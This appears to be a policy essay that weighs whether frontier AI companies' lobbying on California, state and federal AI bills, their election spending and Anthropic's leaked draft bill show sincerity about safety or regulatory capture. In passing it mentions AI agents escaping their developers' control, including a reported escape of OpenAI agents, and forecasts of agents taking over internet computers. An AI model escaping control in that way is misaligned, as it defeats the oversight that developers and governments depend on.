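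SB 1047, the 2024 bill, would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to have a written safety plan, a way to shut the model down and, from 2026, a yearly outside audit, and it would have let the state's attorney general sue them. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI told the bill's sponsor on 21 August 2024 that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. That month it endorsed three federal bills, none of which would have required companies to test anything.

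OpenAI's support for federal regulation then weakened before it grew stronger. In March 2025 the company proposed that developers work with the federal government voluntarily and get relief from state laws in return. In May 2025 Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead, two years after he had asked it for a licensing system. In September 2026 the company wanted mandatory national rules. Altman may have changed his mind twice about the danger, but the changes also followed the political mood in Washington, as they would have if the company were pursuing its own advantage.

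Anthropic, by contrast, published a letter in July 2024 offering to support SB 1047 if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a proposed new state agency and limit the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred. The bill's sponsor accepted much of this. On the day OpenAI declared its opposition, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

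Amodei described this episode in a long post on 7 December 2026. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a report by a Chinese financial news service, he had expected a veto unless at least one large AI company was neutral. He drafted several alternative structures for the bill himself, wrote most of the letter proposing amendments, and telephoned the governor to repeat Anthropic's position. His explanation is believable, but we cannot check it against the result, because the veto came anyway. The amendments also made the law easier on Anthropic. What counts in the company's favour is that the requests it made to the sponsor were public at the time, and that it gave qualified support to a bill every large competitor disliked. (Elon Musk, who owns xAI, also backed it.)

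SB 53, the transparency law of 2025, was a much easier test. Anthropic endorsed it before the legislature's final vote, saying it would formalise practices that Anthropic and other frontier developers already followed. Since the law would require little change from Anthropic, the endorsement fits either motive, safety or capture. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European code or a federal testing agreement. The final law has a narrower version that lets companies meet the incident-reporting duty through a federal rule the state has recognised. Meta called the law a positive step once the governor had signed it, when it gave up nothing by saying so. Google seems to have taken no public position of its own, although trade groups it belongs to opposed the bill.

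A company's support for stricter state laws would be stronger evidence of its sincerity. Anthropic's *Policy* page lists New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 among the laws the company has advocated. Amodei says Anthropic also pushed for bills stronger than SB 53 in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. He believes the company played a key part in the Illinois law, which he calls the strongest in the country. Anthropic's support for the outside audits in that law is some evidence of sincerity, though weaker if Bullock is right that the auditors will be lenient.

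### Money in elections

Leading the Future is a super PAC, a group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments and campaigns for light national rules in place of state laws. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Super PACs must disclose their donors to the Federal Election Commission. The main gifts to Leading the Future came from Andreessen Horowitz, the firm that made the capture charge in 2023, and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna, who together gave $25 million in 2025.

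The Brockmans gave their own money, and OpenAI does not appear among the large donors. Still, Brockman helped fund the main campaign against strict state laws about a year before he and Altman argued publicly for limits on AI's capabilities. He could consistently want strong federal limits and no state ones, but the candidates Leading the Future backed were unlikely to vote for strong federal limits.

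Meta has committed a reported $65 million to groups that support industry-friendly candidates in state elections. Google is not publicly linked to an AI campaign of that size, although its money may reach elections through trade associations, where it is harder to trace.

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules, and later reports put the total at $40 million. Neither figure can be confirmed from federal election records, because Public First Action is a non-profit that generally need not name its donors. The super PACs it finances list it, rather than Anthropic, in their filings. The evidence for the funding is Anthropic's announcement, the press reports and Amodei's acknowledgement in December that the company had paid for opposition to Leading the Future. Anthropic wants developers to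 disclose more, and it could have given the money more openly.

The gift is modest as a costly signal. At the revenue Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, $40 million is about five hours of sales. The gift may have hurt Anthropic more politically than financially, since the Trump administration wanted to override the state laws that Public First Action defends, and the first gift came two weeks before Hegseth's deadline in the Pentagon dispute. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to oppose a group that wanted rules Anthropic disliked. The gift became harder to explain in October, when the press learned that Anthropic was circulating a bill that would have overridden some of the same state laws.

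### The promise that Anthropic withdrew

In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, under which it would not train or release models beyond certain capability levels until it had adequate safeguards. Its commitment to pause if the safeguards were late, whatever its competitors did, was close to an ideal costly signal.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with one that no longer contained the unilateral commitment to pause. It gave several reasons:

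- If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe.
- Researchers still could not measure reliably whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold.
- The strongest security measures were beyond what one company could achieve alone.
- Governments had not acted as Anthropic had hoped when it made the promise.

The new policy offers regular risk reports, outside review and a published safety roadmap. Anthropic would still consider delaying a model if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

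Anthropic's main reason is a respectable one, the same prisoner's dilemma that companies cite for wanting the state involved. But the dilemma already existed in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. By 2026, the company had far more revenue to lose by keeping it, and its models were approaching the levels at which a pause might have been necessary. Anthropic would also judge for itself whether it was in the lead.

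The decision looks less bad beside the other companies' policies. OpenAI said in April 2025 that it might loosen its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google said in its framework that its adoption of some measures could depend on whether others adopted them. Meta promised in its 2025 framework to stop developing any model that reached its "critical" level of risk, but it has not announced one that did.

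Anthropic later did some of what the old policy was meant to secure. It delayed the first stage of its next model by six weeks, and Amodei writes that outside evaluators have begun working inside the company. He still calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expresses much the same fears but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail. So concern for safety does not by itself lead to Anthropic's policy. Amodei and Lifland reach different conclusions because they disagree about how long a safe solution will take and whether China would join a pause.

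### Anthropic's draft bill

On 10 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published its Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals for regulating itself and its largest competitors. The proposals would cover developers that train a model with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include well-funded laboratories with little revenue, which California's revenue threshold misses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that the proposals would bring new accusations that Anthropic wanted to lock in its dominance.

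Anthropic's proposals were stricter than OpenAI's, at least on paper. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that Anthropic wanted the government to be able to block or reverse a release, while the independent evaluator in OpenAI's federal plan, published eight days earlier, could not block one.

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been giving to congressional offices. The draft would let the government stop a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) carried the same figures the next day.

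Even then, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). The draft barred any other agency or official from suspending a model. Evaluators would register with the department and could take payment from the laboratory they were examining, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. They would have 72 hours to report any imminent risk they found.

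The table compares the draft with the framework it came from and with the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress.

| Clause | Anthropic's framework (June) | FRONTIER Act (July) | Anthropic's draft (October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger that justifies stopping a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | The same figures, but only for biological weapons, cyberattacks and escaped models |
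| Who can stop it | An agency, either directly or through a court | The commerce secretary, with a hearing afterwards | A federal court, if the Commerce Department persuades it |
| Who can be an evaluator | Those who meet published standards; officials would explore licensing | Those with a Commerce Department licence | Those who register and certify themselves |
| Who pays the evaluator | Preferably the government or a common fund | The developer that hires it | The developer may pay, but not according to the result |
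| State laws | Congress overrides them only if the federal regime is at least as strong as the framework | States lose their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports | States lose those rules and the power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk |
| Keeping the rules current | Yearly review of who is covered, with some power to write rules | Officials write rules on matters such as required corrections | The Commerce Department cannot set standards for evaluators or for a safe model |

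The framework was itself weaker than the FRONTIER Act on some points. For example, it would give a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while the Act allows 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, credits the draft with better provisions than the Act on security, escaped models and the automation of AI research. A company that only wanted light rules would have had little reason to add them.

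### The objections

Safety advocates objected most strongly to the court procedure. The judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry" and pointed out that it did not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model in use.

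The judge would already have found a grave risk before weighing anything, but that finding is a yes-or-no threshold. Suppose an order would cost the developer and its customers $3 billion. A model that threatened $2 billion in damage and one that threatened $2 trillion would both pass the threshold, and the text would then direct the judge to consider the same $3 billion in each case. A sensible judge would notice the difference, but a company's lawyers would argue that Congress had left the size of the threatened damage out on purpose.

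The word "imminent" is another difficulty. In September, Amodei warned that agents might take over the internet's computers in six to twelve months. A court might well decide that a danger that far off was not imminent, and so refuse to act on the forecast that had persuaded him to slow down. *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, points out that no publicly known AI accident would have met the draft's threshold. That includes the escape of OpenAI's agents in July, although a court would have to consider what such agents might do next as well as what they had done.

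Bullock expected the draft's evaluators, like the auditors in Illinois, to compete by being lenient. The ban on payment by result would not prevent this, because a laboratory could pay an evaluator the same $1 million whether it passed or failed a model and still decide whom to hire next year. In June, Anthropic had warned against "evaluator shopping" and suggested that officials rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Neither idea seems to be in the draft.

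Calvin thought the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order restricting a frontier model, since it would stop state courts and legislatures from suspending one over catastrophic risk. Only a new act of Congress could make the rules stricter, because the Commerce Department could not raise the federal standards. Hashim found this indefensible for a company whose co-founder Jack Clark thinks AI might be fully improving itself by 2027.

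### How Anthropic answered

Anthropic has described the draft in three ways. In October a spokesperson said the bill represented the framework's proposals, which were "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later Anthony Cimino, who runs the company's federal lobbying, called it a translation of those ideas that a few offices had wanted to see, and said it did not include everything Anthropic wanted to become law. In December Amodei said it was not even a first draft of a real bill and that he had not read it. He took responsibility for two mistakes: the team had packaged the language as a complete bill, and its preemption clause was too broad.

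Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino's reply at length. Cimino conceded most on preemption, saying Anthropic would change the text to make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut a model down. He also explained that some members of Congress would not vote for a bill that left state laws alone. That is an ordinary reason to compromise, but it does not explain why Anthropic included the compromise in its opening offer.

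He defended the harm thresholds by saying they came from California law, but accepted that it was probably time to reconsider them. The figures do match, but California uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for and report on, while the draft would use them to decide when the government may stop a model. A threshold that is reasonable for planning and reporting could be too high for an emergency. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures for its emergency orders, so this objection applies to the Act as well.

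Cimino compared the court procedure for blocking a model to emergency orders against workplace and chemical hazards, and said the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse. Mowshowitz answered that a workplace hazard does not threaten permanent harm to everyone, and that even then officials can get a temporary order before the employer has been heard. He wanted the government to be able to take a model down first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge. The FRONTIER Act is closer to his proposal.

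Cimino also said that the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. That is hard to reconcile with a clause forbidding any other agency to suspend a model, unless the clause covers only suspensions for the listed risks. If Cimino is right, the government could issue another order like the June one against Fable 5.

Anthropic does not appear to have published corrected text by 8 December. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that Amodei considered the company's position on regulation unchanged and would lobby state and federal legislators himself in the coming months.

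### What the draft says about motive

虎嗅网 sees the draft as a moat against new competitors. Only OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI would meet the framework's thresholds today, and a newcomer that grew past them would have to pay for a safety team, evaluations and reports the five already have. The site also sees the timing as an advertisement to investors before Anthropic's share sale, but Anthropic did not choose the date of the leak. The moat argument is also hard to reconcile with the complaint that audits would be cheap and easy, because a newcomer could buy the same cheap audit.

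The first view has better support. The draft would have eased the rules for OpenAI and Google as much as for Anthropic, so it would not have raised rivals' costs. It looks more like corrosive capture, since it would also have closed off stricter state laws. Hashim and Mowshowitz think Anthropic was protecting itself from an administration that had already punished it. Fear of arbitrary officials is a real motive, distinct from safety and market position. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because in 2024, long before its quarrel with the Pentagon, Anthropic was already trying to limit officials' power to act before any harm occurred.

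Amodei's statement that he did not read the draft is believable because it is embarrassing to admit. It suggests that the weak text reflects his staff's habits more than his own aims. That should not reassure legislators much, since they will mostly deal with the staff. His statement is also hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's endorsement in October. Anthropic did well in 2024 on the test of whether private requests match public ones, but failed it in 2026.

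### The signs, company by company

The table marks each entry by what it suggests. "Silent" means there is too little evidence to judge, and "fits both" means a company could have done the same whether it sought safety or market position. Anthropic's column is fuller partly because it has asked for more and partly because its draft leaked. Google and Meta may have sent Congress worse text that has not become public.

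| Sign | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a cost that rivals avoided | Silent: it delayed GPT-5.6, but during an official review | Points to safety: it refused the Pentagon's terms and delayed training by six weeks | Silent | Silent |
| Supported binding rules before they passed | Fits both: against SB 1047, for mandatory federal rules in 2026 | Fits both on SB 53, which copied its own practice; points slightly to safety on SB 1047 and Illinois | Points slightly to market position: against SB 1047, no position of its own on SB 53 | Fits both: against SB 1047, which it said would harm open models |
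| Accepted enforcement against itself | Fits both: its June plan had no power to block, its September request included "gates" | Mixed: strong in the June framework, weak in the October draft | Fits both: it prefers developers to certify their own models | Points to market position: it rejects review before release |
| Asked for the same things in private as in public | Points slightly to market position: its European lobbying in 2022 | Mixed: yes on SB 1047, no on the federal draft | Silent, apart from its European lobbying | Silent |
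| Election spending | Silent for the company; its president gave to opponents of strict state laws | Fits both: a reported $40 million for candidates who favour safety rules | Silent | Points to market position: a reported $65 million for industry-friendly candidates |
| Kept promises that became expensive | Fits both: it reserved the right to loosen safeguards if a rival did | Fits both: it dropped its promise to pause alone, and gave reasons that a sincere company could hold | Fits both: some safeguards depend on what others do | Silent: nothing has yet tested its promise to stop |
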